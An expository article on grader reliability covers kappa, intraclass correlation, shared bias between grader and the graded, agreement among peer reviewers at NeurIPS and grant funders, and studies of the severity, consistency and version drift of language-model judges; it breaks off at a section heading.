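# Grader reliability when the evaluator and the evaluated share a review process

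## What do reliability, validity and a shared review process mean?

Grading means giving a piece of work a score, a rank or a pass-or-fail verdict. Teachers do this with essays, referees with journal submissions, and auditors with company accounts. Over the past few years, AI developers have handed much of their grading to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models can read thousands of answers in the time a person needs to read a few. A "grader" is any person, model or panel that scores a piece of work, and a "judge" is a language model used as a grader.

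A grade is informative because the grader and the maker of the work mostly make different mistakes. For example, an examiner who understands a theorem notices when a student does not. When the grader and the maker share a model, a rubric, a conversation or an employer, they may also share mistakes, and the grade can be high for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the work.

Suppose a student gives an essay to a chatbot and gets 74 out of 100. The chatbot suggests a sharper opening and a counterargument in the fourth paragraph. The student adopts both and asks for a new mark in the same chat, and this time gets 88. The essay may well be better. It may also have moved closer to the way this chatbot writes, which doesn't necessarily make it better. The chatbot's earlier advice was also still in the conversation and may have influenced the second mark. The score alone can't distinguish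 between these explanations.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how closely repeated or independent gradings of the same work agree. Validity is how well a score supports the conclusion drawn from it, in this case that the work is good.

A bathroom scale can give reliable readings that are not valid measures of weight. Suppose the scale reads 3 kg too high, and a man who weighs 70 kg steps on it five times and gets 73.0, 73.1, 73.0, 72.9 and 73.0. The readings are very reliable, but they all overstate his weight. He can still use them to tell whether he has lost weight since last month, because the 3 kg error cancels out when he subtracts one reading from another.

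The same reading can be valid for one question and invalid for another, which is why Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, placed validity in the meaning of the scores rather than in the test itself. Kane, in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, likewise held that people validate a proposed interpretation or use of scores. Hathcoat (2013), in *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment*, describes a rival, instrument-based camp that disputes this view. Messick's view is more useful for a shared grader, because the student's 88 might be decent evidence that the essay meets the chatbot's criteria but poor evidence that a stranger would admire it.

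Messick also named the way a shared grader goes wrong. One of his two main threats to validity is "construct-irrelevant variance", meaning differences in scores that come from something other than the quality being tested. He called this variance *reliable*, so repeating the test will not expose it. His example is a reading-comprehension test whose passage some pupils already know well. Those pupils would score high every time, but their scores would overstate how well they read.

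Judges show the same gap. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested whether judges' verdicts stay the same when an edit doesn't affect the relevant quality, and whether they change when a small edit does. At a matched level of stability, the judges scored 0.945 on the first test and only 0.319 on the second. They tended to detect edits that made a claim broader and miss edits that made it more confident. Such a judge could give a hedged essay and an overconfident one the same mark every time, and checking only for consistency would miss the problem.

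Papers in this literature use terms loosely, so a claim that a judge is "reliable" needs checking. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) uses the word for several properties, including accuracy against known labels and resistance to bias. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses it for both a judge's own consistency and its alignment with human graders, though it measures the two separately.

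### What goes into a score

A simple model helps to keep the sources of error apart:

$$\text{score} = \text{quality} + \text{shared bias} + \text{the grader's own bias} + \text{noise}$$

Quality is what the grade is supposed to measure. Shared bias is an error that the grader has in common with the maker of the work or with other graders. The grader's own bias is consistent and specific to that grader. It includes severity, a tendency to score the same work lower or higher than others do, and halo, which means letting one good feature raise the marks for the rest. Noise is error that changes from one reading to the next, because of the examiner's mood, for example, or the randomness in how a language-model judge picks its words.

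Averaging repeated gradings by the same grader reduces the noise but not the biases. In a made-up example, the essay's true quality is 70, the shared bias is +8, the grader's own bias is +4, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points. A single grading is around 82, give or take 5. The standard deviation of an average falls with the square root of the number of gradings, so averaging 25 of them reduces the noise to 1 point. The average is still around 82, which is 12 points above the essay's true quality.

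Averaging over 25 *different* graders helps more, provided that their individual biases scatter around zero. These then roughly cancel, and the average drops towards 78. The 8 points of shared bias would remain even with a thousand graders of the same kind.

In practice, nobody can observe the four terms separately. What counts as shared bias also depends on who is on the panel. If ten copies of one model all favor a confident opening, nobody can tell from their scores alone whether that preference is a bias or a response to quality. The bias becomes visible only when the panel's scores are compared with those of a grader who doesn't share it, or when the panel grades works whose correct scores are known on other grounds.

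### Measuring agreement

The crudest measure of agreement between two graders is the percentage of cases in which they give the same verdict. McHugh, writing in the journal *Biochemia Medica*, recounts the objection that the statistician Jacob Cohen raised in the 1960s: people who do not know the right answer will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. With $P_a$ for the observed agreement and $P_c$ for the chance agreement,

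$$\kappa = \frac{P_a - P_c}{1 - P_c}$$

Suppose two graders each pass 90 essays out of 100 and agree on 84. If they each passed 90% of essays at random, they would both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance alone would give 82% agreement. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is therefore (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. The graders hardly agree on which essays are bad, which is what the school employs them to identify. They both pass 82 essays and both fail 2, so the second grader passes eight of the ten essays the first one fails.

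Real data can be even more lopsided. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters scored extracts from medical records, and on one item they reached 97% agreement with a kappa of 0.027 (in Fleiss' version, which handles more than two raters). Nearly all the answers to that item were the same, so the raters had almost no chance to show that they could tell cases apart. The 97% agreement is therefore no evidence that the raters were good, though the low kappa is only weak evidence that they were bad. Statisticians have criticised Cohen's way of estimating chance agreement, and *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* discusses a newer alternative by Gwet.

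Kappa can be misleading for a shared grader because its usual derivation attributes every agreement to either chance or knowledge. When two graders agree because they have the same wrong idea, the formula counts that agreement as knowledge. Two copies of one model could have a kappa of 0.9 and both be wrong on every case that matters.

When the grades are numbers, researchers mostly use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the works rather than from differences between graders and noise. An ICC of 0.6 means that 60% of the variation comes from differences between the works. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, list ten forms of the ICC and ask researchers to state which one they used, because different forms can lead to different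 interpretations.

A "consistency" ICC ignores a steady gap between two graders, while an "absolute agreement" ICC counts the gap as error. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing both. If the consistency figure is clearly higher, they conclude that the scores contain a systematic bias, and if the figures are nearly equal, that they do not. This comparison can only detect a bias on which the graders differ. If both graders mark 8 points too high, the two figures will still be nearly equal.

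If one grader is unreliable, a panel helps, and the Spearman–Brown formula, which dates from 1910, gives the amount. With $\rho$ for the reliability of a single grader, the reliability of the average of $k$ graders is

$$R_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

If one grader has a reliability of 0.5, two graders together have a reliability of 0.67 and four have 0.8. Reliability approaches 1 as the number of graders increases.

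Under the score model, that should not reassure anybody about a panel whose members share a bias. Suppose quality varies across the essays with a variance of 1, the shared bias with a variance of 0.5, and the graders' own biases and noise together with a variance of 1, all independent. Quality and shared bias are the same for every grader of a given essay, so the ICC counts both, giving 1.5 out of 2.5, or 0.6. The average of ten such graders has a reliability of 0.94. If all of that reflected quality, the average would correlate with true quality at about 0.97. The actual correlation is 0.79, and adding more graders of the same kind cannot raise it above 0.82. Spearman–Brown still correctly predicts agreement with another panel of the same kind.

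### How a language model grades

A judge can be an ordinary language model called by a program. The program assembles a prompt, the text that the model receives, from an instruction, the original task, the work to be graded and sometimes a reference answer. The model writes a reply, often some reasoning followed by a verdict, and the program extracts the verdict. Because the model's word choice is partly random, a second run on the same prompt may produce an 8 instead of a 7.

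The instruction can be as simple as "rate this essay from 1 to 10", in which case the model's training determines what counts as a good essay. Or it can include a rubric, a list of criteria with or without points attached. A rubric reduces the influence of the judge's own preferences, but makes the ratings depend on who wrote it.

Developers also choose between scoring works singly and scoring them in pairs, where the judge reads two answers to the same task and picks the better one. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* used both methods, with pairs from two public collections of comparisons (894 from one and 1,997 from the other) and 200 single answers graded on three levels. Pairing removes the effect of severity, since a judge that marks everything high still has to choose, but it doesn't remove a bias towards one of the two makers. If the judge favours its own prose and one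 of the two answers is its own, that bias affects the choice in full.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) tested a checklist judge on 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten elements, and Zhu constructed the answers so that the elements in each were known. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 then gave a yes or no for each element. On the 180 answers for which it returned usable verdicts, its totals correlated with the true totals at 0.92. But they were too high by about half an element per answer, because the judge accepted 10.4% of absent elements and rejected only 0.1% of present ones. As with the bathroom scale, the ranking was good but the scores were biased, so a pass mark applied to them would let too many answers through.

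Zhu's main point concerns the shortcut of computing a reliability figure from the judge's verdicts alone, which is tempting because many teams have no true answers to compare them with. One such figure, KR-20, measures how consistent the lines of a checklist are with one another. It is closely related to Spearman–Brown, with checklist lines in place of graders. The ten lines had an average correlation of 0.098 with one another, and putting that into the formula with $k = 10$ gives 0.52. KR-20 was 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on the true answers, which contain no grading error.

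Reporting 0.52 as the judge's reliability would therefore have described the set of answers rather than the judge. In simulations, Zhu held the judge's error rate fixed, varied only how much the answers differed from one another, and found that the coefficient rose from 0.01 to 0.68. Zhu admits that the near-tie on the real verdicts was partly luck, because the judge's errors happened to cluster in a way that raised the coefficient. The experiment also used only one judge and artificial answers. But the argument rests more on the design than on the data. With one judge and one prompt, nothing about the grader varies, so its effect can't be separated out from the scores. Running the same prompt many times does not help much, since it measures only the randomness in the model's choice of words. To support a claim about the judge, a study needs known right answers, or it has to vary the judge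 or the prompt's wording.

### Ways to share a review process

Grader and maker can have several things in common, often more than one at a time.

- They can be the same model, in which case whatever misled it during the writing is still there during the marking. A novelist who proofreads her own manuscript reads the word she meant to type.
- They can be related models, which grew out of the same earlier model, learned from much the same text, or learned one from the other's output. Two cooks who learned from the same grandmother will both find the stew salty enough.
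- They can work from the same rubric, so that whatever is missing from the list goes both undone and unmarked. If neither the driving instructor's checklist nor the examiner's has a line for night driving, people who have never driven in the dark will pass.
- They can sit in the same conversation, where the grader has already read the maker's explanations and perhaps its own earlier praise. A friend who has heard the wedding speech in rehearsal all week is a bad guide to whether the guests will laugh.
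- They can belong to the same feedback loop (a review loop), in which somebody changes the work in response to the grader's score or comments and then sends it back for another grade. A pupil who rewrites until the tutor stops objecting has learned, among other things, what this tutor objects to.
- They can have the same employer or paymaster, so that a harsh grade costs the grader something. House buyers are wary of a survey that the seller paid for.

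Each kind of sharing has a different remedy. Opening a new window ends the shared conversation but doesn't change the model. Using an unrelated model as the grader removes similarities that come from a shared model family, but if it is given the old rubric, the rubric's gaps remain. The measured effect with the most familiar name is self-preference, a judge's tendency to score its own output above equally good output from others.

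Unlike the rest, a feedback loop can create a shared bias where there was none. If the student writes ten versions of the essay and keeps the one with the highest mark, that version is probably better than the average one, but it probably also fits the grader's private tastes better and had a lucky reading. A second grading by the same grader removes the luck but not the fit with the grader's tastes, because a bias that was once only the grader's is now built into the essay. Carried far enough, this becomes over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising after the quality has stopped improving.

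The student with the 88 could learn a good deal about the essay's 14-point gain from three more gradings, each averaged over a few readings to reduce noise. If the same chatbot, in a new window with no trace of its advice, gives the revised essay 85, then 3 of the 14 points came from the conversation. If a teacher who had no part in the revision gives the first draft 70 and the second 74, then 4 points reflect improvement and the other 7 reflect a fit with the chatbot that the teacher does not share. The teacher grades more severely than the chatbot, but this does not affect the difference between the two drafts. Even the 4 points may overstate the improvement if the teacher and the chatbot both overvalue sharp openings.

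## How far do human graders agree with each other?

The teacher who gave the student's two drafts 70 and 74 had no part in the revision, but she is only one grader. A colleague might have given them 62 and 71, or preferred the first draft. How much to trust one expert's grade depends on how closely experts agree. Much of the evidence comes from scientific peer review, where several specialists grade the same manuscript or grant application.

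*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The mean ICC for a single reviewer was 0.34, so only about a third of the variation in ratings came from differences between manuscripts. The mean kappa was 0.17.

Even the mean of 0.34 may be too high, because larger studies found lower agreement. Bornmann and colleagues suspect that journals publish small studies mainly when they report high agreement. When they gave large studies more weight, the mean fell to 0.23. Neither the scientific field nor hiding the authors' names had a detectable effect on agreement.

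Journals usually ask more than one reviewer. With a reliability of 0.34 for one reviewer, the Spearman–Brown formula puts the reliability of three reviewers' average rating at (3 × 0.34) / (1 + 2 × 0.34), or about 0.61. Six reviewers are needed to pass 0.75, which researchers commonly treat as good. If the true reliability for one reviewer is 0.23, the average of three reaches only 0.47.

Low reliability also limits how strongly any grader's scores can correlate with one human's. Even a grader whose scores exactly matched the reviewers' average opinion would correlate with a single reviewer at only √0.34, or 0.58. The same ceiling applies to an AI judge that developers check against one human rating per item.

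### Two committees for the same papers

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, look back at an experiment they ran in 2014 as programme chairs of NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. They picked about 10% of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each one to two independent committees. For the 166 papers that completed the process, the decisions were:

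| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 |

The committees agreed on 123 papers, or 74%. Since they accepted 43 and 44 papers, random decisions at those rates would have matched 61% of the time, so kappa is (0.741 − 0.613) / (1 − 0.613), or about 0.33. Authors were more struck that committee 2 rejected 21 of the 43 papers that committee 1 accepted, which meant that about half the programme depended on which committee read the papers. The sample is small, and Cortes and Lawrence estimate that between 38% and a little over 60% of accepted papers would be accepted again in a rerun.

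Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, after submissions had grown more than fivefold. The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%; random decisions would have produced 35.1% disagreement. This gives a kappa of 0.34. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. The researchers counted as agreements 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. Without these papers, the disagreement rises to 26.6%.

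When the organisers showed the responsible chairs the other committee's reviews of these papers, the chairs called the paper borderline in 48% of their answers, stood by their own committee's decision in 45% and conceded that the other committee was right in 7%. Committees had also marked some decisions in advance as ones they would not mind changing, and counting disagreements over those decisions as agreements reduces the disagreement rate to 16.0%. But the committees found it no easier to agree on the best papers. They chose 29 and 25 papers for special presentation, and only 3 papers were on both lists.

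Agreement between committees doesn't show that they chose good papers, since committees that accepted papers for their long reference lists would also agree perfectly. Cortes and Lawrence therefore compared review scores with the papers' citations seven years later. Among accepted papers, the correlation was not significant (0.05), and among rejected papers it was weak (0.22). Citations are a rough measure of quality, though, and a correlation is harder to find among accepted papers because their scores cover a narrower range.

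### Grant applications

Agreement among grant reviewers tends to be lower still. In *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*, Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012) analysed 23,414 reviews from the Austrian Science Fund and found an ICC of 0.26 for a single review. Each proposal receives 2.8 reviews on average, which raises the reliability to 0.50.

*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) started from 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders. The intraclass correlation (ICC) ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 for a single review and from 0.50 to 0.65 for an application's average score. To reach 0.75, the Norwegian Cancer Society would need 8 reviewers per application and the Foundation Dam 14, but both use fewer than five on average.

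Among academic fields, the humanities had the highest reliability in the Austrian study but the most reviewer disagreement in the Norwegian one. Both results can be true because the Norwegian comparison measures only how many points reviewers differ by, while the Austrian measure, the ICC, also depends on how much the proposals differ. Mutz and colleagues estimated that Austrian humanities proposals varied more than twice as much as those in the natural sciences. Reviewers can differ more on each proposal and still rank the proposals more consistently if the proposals vary enough.

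Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) report the lowest agreement, in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*. They had 43 reviewers grade 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and found no agreement about quality. The outcome appeared to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposal. However, this was a hard test, because reviewers may agree about which applications are poor and still rank good ones differently. According to the same team's *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017), 16 of the applications had won funding at the first attempt, and the other nine were early versions of applications that won it later.

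One exception is *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, which reports high agreement among experts who assess applications for European Union research grants. The paper warns that its results are hard to compare with those of other studies because procedures and statistics differ. It also suggests that the high quality of the proposals may explain part of the agreement. If nearly every application scores high, reviewers' scores will be close together even when they rank the applications differently.

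### Does kappa make reviewers look worse than they are?

*Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* (Baethge, Franklin and Mertens, 2013) argues that the usual view of agreement between peer reviewers is too pessimistic. In 74.3% of 529 pairs of reviews at *Deutsches Ärzteblatt International*, a German medical journal, both reviewers favoured publication, usually after revision, or both favoured rejection. However, kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.16.

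Kappa is only 0.16 because reviewers recommended publication about four times out of five, so they would have agreed about 70% of the time by chance. Gwet's coefficient estimates chance agreement as twice the product of the shares of reviews for and against publication (2 × 0.81 × 0.19, or about 30%), which gives 0.63 for the same reviews. On a common scale, 0.16 is "poor" and 0.63 is "substantial". Baethge and colleagues conclude that the agreement is good enough for an editor's purposes.

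But an editor also needs to know how much a second opinion adds. When one reviewer recommended publication, a second agreed 84% of the time, compared with about 81% expected by chance. For rejection, the figures are 31% and 19%. The reviewers could tell manuscripts apart a little, and measuring their agreement with Gwet's coefficient doesn't change how well they did so. The editors had already turned down 40% of submissions before review, which probably removed the easiest cases and left the reviewers with harder ones.

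By the same calculation, reviewers at both NeurIPS and the German journal agree more on whichever verdict is more common. At NeurIPS in 2014, the committees agreed 82% of the time on rejection and 51% on acceptance, while reviewers at the German journal agreed more on acceptance than on rejection. This puts in doubt the popular claim that reviewers recognise bad work more easily than good work, which the NeurIPS figures alone seem to support.

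*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* reports agreement on funding decisions separately from agreement on scores. Pairs of grant reviewers agreed on whether to fund poor applications in 81–82% of cases and the best applications in 33–35%, but their scores were further apart on the poor ones.

### Can disagreement be useful?

Some researchers don't want reviewers to agree too much. Bornmann and colleagues quote two of them. Bailar regards very high agreement as a sign that an editor has picked reviewers who are too alike, and Langfeldt argues that low agreement may mean a panel represents many competent views of what good research is. For example, a statistician and a surgeon should notice different problems in a clinical trial. In the Norwegian data, hand-picked subject experts disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers, although Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted the opposite.

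This is a good reason to use diverse panels, but it does little to justify small ones. If a field contains five reasonable views of a proposal and the funder asks three people, the applicant's chances depend on which views those three hold. Hesselberg and colleagues compare reviewers to a thermometer whose readings, taken moments apart, differ by 3 °C. Such a thermometer would be unreliable even if there were a good reason for the variation.

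### How graders differ, and how to measure it

People who study essay marking distinguish several habits that make graders disagree. Besides severity and halo, these habits include central tendency, or staying near the middle of the scale, so that brilliant and terrible essays get similar marks. Another is drift, a change in standards over time, as when a marker becomes more generous after a hundred weak essays.

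Grant reviewers show some of the same habits. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, found that a reviewer's general leniency predicted the scores they gave. An investigator in the NIH study explains in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) that individual reviewers were consistent with themselves but differed in how they turned a number of weaknesses into a score. Whole panels can differ too. *Assessing the potential of a Bayesian ranking* describes a mathematics panel for European Union grants that seemed reluctant to give high scores, and other panels whose scoring changed between calls. But those panels graded different applications, so some of the difference in scores may reflect differences in quality.

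Some essays need more than one grader so that we can tell a harsh grader from a weak batch of essays. Suppose Anna gives essays A, B and C marks of 6, 7 and 8, and Ben gives essays C, D and E marks of 6, 7 and 8. Both average 7, but Anna gave essay C an 8 and Ben gave it a 6, which suggests that Ben is 2 points harsher and that Anna would have given essay E about 10. One shared essay is weak evidence, since Ben may just have disliked it, so the graders need many essays in common.

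The many-facet Rasch model applies this reasoning to all the essays, graders and criteria at once. It treats each mark as a step on a ladder. With $P_k$ for the probability that a grader gives mark $k$,

$$\ln\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \text{quality} - \text{difficulty of the criterion} - \text{severity} - \text{height of step } k$$

In the model, a harsher grader makes each step up the scale harder by the same amount, which the model estimates. It can also flag halo and central tendency, which make marks vary less than the model predicts, and drift, which is a change in severity from week to week.

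Generalizability theory divides the total variation in scores among its sources. The model that Cortes and Lawrence used to calibrate NeurIPS scores does the same. They estimated a variance of 1.28 for paper quality, 0.24 for reviewer severity and 1.27 for each reviewer's individual opinion of each paper. The reliability of a single raw score is therefore 1.28 / (1.28 + 0.24 + 1.27), or 0.46. Removing severity completely would raise it to 0.50, while adding a second reviewer would raise it to 0.63 even with no correction for severity. Most of the disagreement is about particular papers, so making harsh reviewers more lenient would not reduce it much.

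Some of that individual opinion changes when the same person grades again. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* had reviewers score the same proposals a second time two weeks later. Reviewers were fairly consistent with themselves and with one another on a proposal without weaknesses, but less so on proposals that had some.

Neither kind of model can separate quality from bias that all the graders share. If every NeurIPS reviewer overvalues difficult mathematics, the 1.28 includes that preference. The same problem arises when researchers apply these models to AI judges.

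Under Cortes and Lawrence's model of the NeurIPS scores, the two committees' average scores should correlate at about 0.75, with reviewer severity removed and three reviewers per paper. The actual correlation was 0.55, which fits a reliability of about 0.29 for one reviewer, close to the journal average. Cortes and Lawrence call 0.55 consistent with their model, but they compare it with 0.50, the model's figure for single reviewers. Each committee's score averaged at least three reviewers. One possible explanation for the gap between 0.75 and 0.55 is that reviewers on the same committee discussed the paper with each other, so their scores had influences in common besides the paper itself.

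### What happens when graders talk

Many funders hold a meeting before settling on final scores. At the NIH, three reviewers read an application closely and score it in advance. At the meeting they announce their scores, the panel discusses the application, and the three give their final scores. The other members then score it privately, and anyone who goes outside the range set by the three has to say so. The procedure itself therefore pushes a panel towards agreement.

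To study how discussion affects agreement, Pier and colleagues (2017) divided 42 experienced NIH reviewers into four panels and gave the panels the same pool of applications. After discussion, members of the same panel agreed more with each other, but the panels agreed less with one another. The researchers had expected both kinds of agreement to increase.

The researchers trace much of this to moments when reviewers discussed what a score should mean, as in the remark that gave the paper its title. The NIH scale labels each of its nine scores with an adjective, but nothing defines the difference between "exceptional" and "outstanding", and the panels worked out different interpretations. The study had only four panels, and each panel normally discusses only the better-scored half of its applications, so the finding that panels diverged needs a larger test.

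Other evidence supports a weaker claim, that discussion increases agreement within a panel but not between panels. Pier and colleagues cite an experiment by Fogelholm's team, which randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels for the same 65 Finnish applications and found that discussion did not improve reliability. At NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between two committees' average scores for the same papers was 0.575 before the authors replied and the reviewers conferred, and 0.586 afterwards. On 24 papers, each committee ended up unanimous, but the two reached opposite decisions.

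Studies of a single panel can't show whether another panel would have settled on the same scores. *Peer review of health research funding proposals* describes a funding round in which agreement appeared to improve after discussion, but there was no second panel for comparison. *NIH peer review*, an analysis of racial disparities in real NIH scores, also found that reviewers' scores varied considerably less after discussion. Of the assigned reviewers who changed their overall score, only 43% changed any of their scores for individual criteria such as significance or innovation. Some of the rest may not have bothered to update the form, but others may have moved their overall score closer to their colleagues' without changing their minds about the criteria.

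A funder can lose reliability when reviewers discuss proposals before scoring them. If three reviewers with a reliability of 0.34 each score separately, their average has a reliability of 0.61. In the extreme case, they talk first and all adopt the view of the most confident member, who is no better a judge than the other two. They then agree perfectly, but their average has a reliability of only 0.34, the same as one reviewer's score. Real discussions rarely go this far. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves only 10–13% of proposals across the funding line.

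Discussion can also make a panel more accurate while increasing disagreement between panels. For some of the disputed NeurIPS papers from 2021, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. If one reviewer spots such an error and tells the rest, they should all lower their scores, and their panel will then differ from one where nobody noticed. Scores also converge when reviewers adopt one member's taste or a local idea of what "outstanding" means, and only the reviewers' written reasons can help an outsider tell which happened.

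## Are AI judges consistent, and are they accurate?

A person who grades the same essay twice may remember the first score or be more tired the second time. An AI judge has neither problem if each grading starts a new conversation, so researchers can study its scoring habits more thoroughly than a human grader's. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve AI judges score student essays three times each, then looked for habits seen in human graders, such as severity and halo effects.

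Sunkavalli, an independent researcher, released the study as a preprint in August 2026. Sunkavalli pre-registered it, which means fixing the hypotheses and tests before collecting the data, but the only evidence for the pre-registration date is the researcher's own file history.

The 2,377 essays come from two collections. The Brazilian collection has 977 practice essays for ENEM, a national school exam, taken from websites where students submit essays for correction. Each has one human score out of 1,000, with no record of who gave it. The English collection has 1,400 essays, each scored by two trained people. The judges were twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Alibaba. One model became unavailable partway through, so only eleven scored the English essays.

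### Severity does not show up in a correlation

On the Brazilian essays, the correlation between each of the twelve judges' scores and the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56, so by the usual measure the judges were about equally good. But on average, Meta's Llama 3.3 scored the essays 30 points higher than the human graders did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower. These two judges were 219 points apart, even though their correlations were 0.50 and 0.53.

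A correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, and its formula uses only each score's distance from that grader's own average:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

If a judge takes 200 points off every essay, its average also drops by 200, so every distance $x_i-\bar{x}$ stays the same, and so does the correlation $r$. Suppose a teacher gives three essays 500, 600 and 700, and a judge gives them 300, 400 and 500. Then $r = 1$, but with a pass mark of 600, the judge fails both essays that the teacher passed.

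Trained people differ much less in severity than AI judges. On the English essays, the two human graders' averages differed by at most 1% of the scale, while those of the most lenient and most severe judges differed by 15–33%. Eleven judges will usually span a wider range than two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the judges' were 8 to 15 times as large.

Severity also accounts for more of the disagreement among judges than among conference reviewers. Excluding differences between essays and topics, severity makes up 42% of the remaining variation in the judges' scores on the Brazilian essays. The same calculation gives 16% for the NeurIPS reviewers. Correcting for severity should therefore help more with judges than it would have at NeurIPS.

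Noise in the human scores partly explains the correlations of around 0.5. On the four sets of English essays, the best AI judge for each set correlated at 0.51–0.69 with one human grader, while a second human correlated at 0.62–0.77 with that same grader. On one set, the best judge had a higher correlation than the second human.

A judge's severity also depends on its instructions. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese rubric, the order of the judges from lenient to severe hardly changed (Kendall's tau was 0.89, where 1 means an identical order and 0 an unrelated one). Rewording the English rubric changed the order more, with a tau of 0.56. Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones moved some judges by more than half a standard deviation of the human scores. Teams therefore can't reuse a severity measurement from one rubric for a different one.

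The gap between the judges' scores and the human graders' scores may also vary with the quality of the essay. The judges scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points higher than the human graders did, and the strongest fifth 216 points lower. Some of this is a statistical artefact, because the essays with the highest human scores include some that their grader happened to score generously, and any second grader would score those lower. Sunkavalli therefore sorted the English essays by one person's scores and compared the judges' scores with the other person's. The pattern held on two of the four sets, disappeared on one and reversed on the last.

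Correcting for these large differences in severity changed the ranking of judges no more than chance could. Sunkavalli ranked the judges before and after the correction by weighted kappa, a version of kappa for ordered scores that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest swap involved a difference of 0.029, and chance alone could produce up to 0.107. The test could only have detected effects larger than about 0.11, which is a lot when all twelve judges score between 0.18 and 0.38, so smaller effects remain possible.

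### Repeated scoring

Only 7.8% of the total variation in scores came from judges scoring the same essay differently on repeated runs, and averaging repeated scores can reduce only that part. Nine of the twelve judges reached a self-consistency of at least 0.80 with a single run, and the other three reached it with two.

Much of this depends on temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. Sunkavalli used a temperature of 0.7, which produced 38–100% of the variation between runs, depending on the judge. At a temperature of 0, the cheaper judges had a self-consistency of 0.90–1.00 without any averaging, and their severity barely changed. Lowering the temperature can therefore make a judge more consistent without making it better at recognising a good essay.

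To measure accuracy, Sunkavalli compared the judges' typical error on the English essays with the typical gap between the two trained people's scores. Even with three runs averaged, the best judge's error was smaller than that gap on only one of the four sets, and barely (2.63 points against 2.74). On another set, its error was almost twice the gap (3.54 against 1.88). Even this comparison favours the judges, because it uses the best of eleven for each set.

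The judges had to answer briefly, with no room to reason before scoring, and all ran on a single platform. Judges that reason first might do better.

### What happens when the judge's version changes

The twelve judges included five pairs of an older and a newer model from the same company, and severity shifted in every pair by more than chance would explain. In the table, negative severity means harsher than the human scores. Some shifts are a point off because of rounding.

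| Change on the Brazilian essays | Severity | Shift | Weighted kappa | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | −101 to −56 | +45 | 0.32 to 0.36 | 0.51 to 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −56 to −189 | −133 | 0.36 to 0.25 | 0.51 to 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −127 to −147 | −19 | 0.36 to 0.35 | 0.55 to 0.56 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | −148 to −23 | +125 | 0.18 to 0.33 | 0.47 to 0.50 |
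| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | +30 to −40 | −71 | 0.38 to 0.38 | 0.50 to 0.53 |

A school that switched its grader from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two year groups would see the average score fall by 133 points even if the pupils wrote equally well. Anyone who tracked only the grader's correlation with human scores would have seen a slight improvement.

Sunkavalli had predicted "silent drift", in which an update changes a judge's severity but not its agreement with people, measured by weighted kappa. Agreement clearly changed in four of the five pairs, which refutes the prediction. Weighted kappa penalises distance from the human scores. Consistent with that, it rose in the two pairs where the newer model was closer to those scores and fell in the two where it was further away. In the fifth pair, the two Llama models were about equally far from the human scores, one above and one below, and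 kappa hardly changed.

All five pairs are models that the companies released under different names, so the study can't measure how often a company changes a model without renaming it, which many people worry about. Sunkavalli did run a fixed set of essays through every judge at intervals to look for such changes, but found only that one model had become unavailable.

### What human-scored anchor essays can repair

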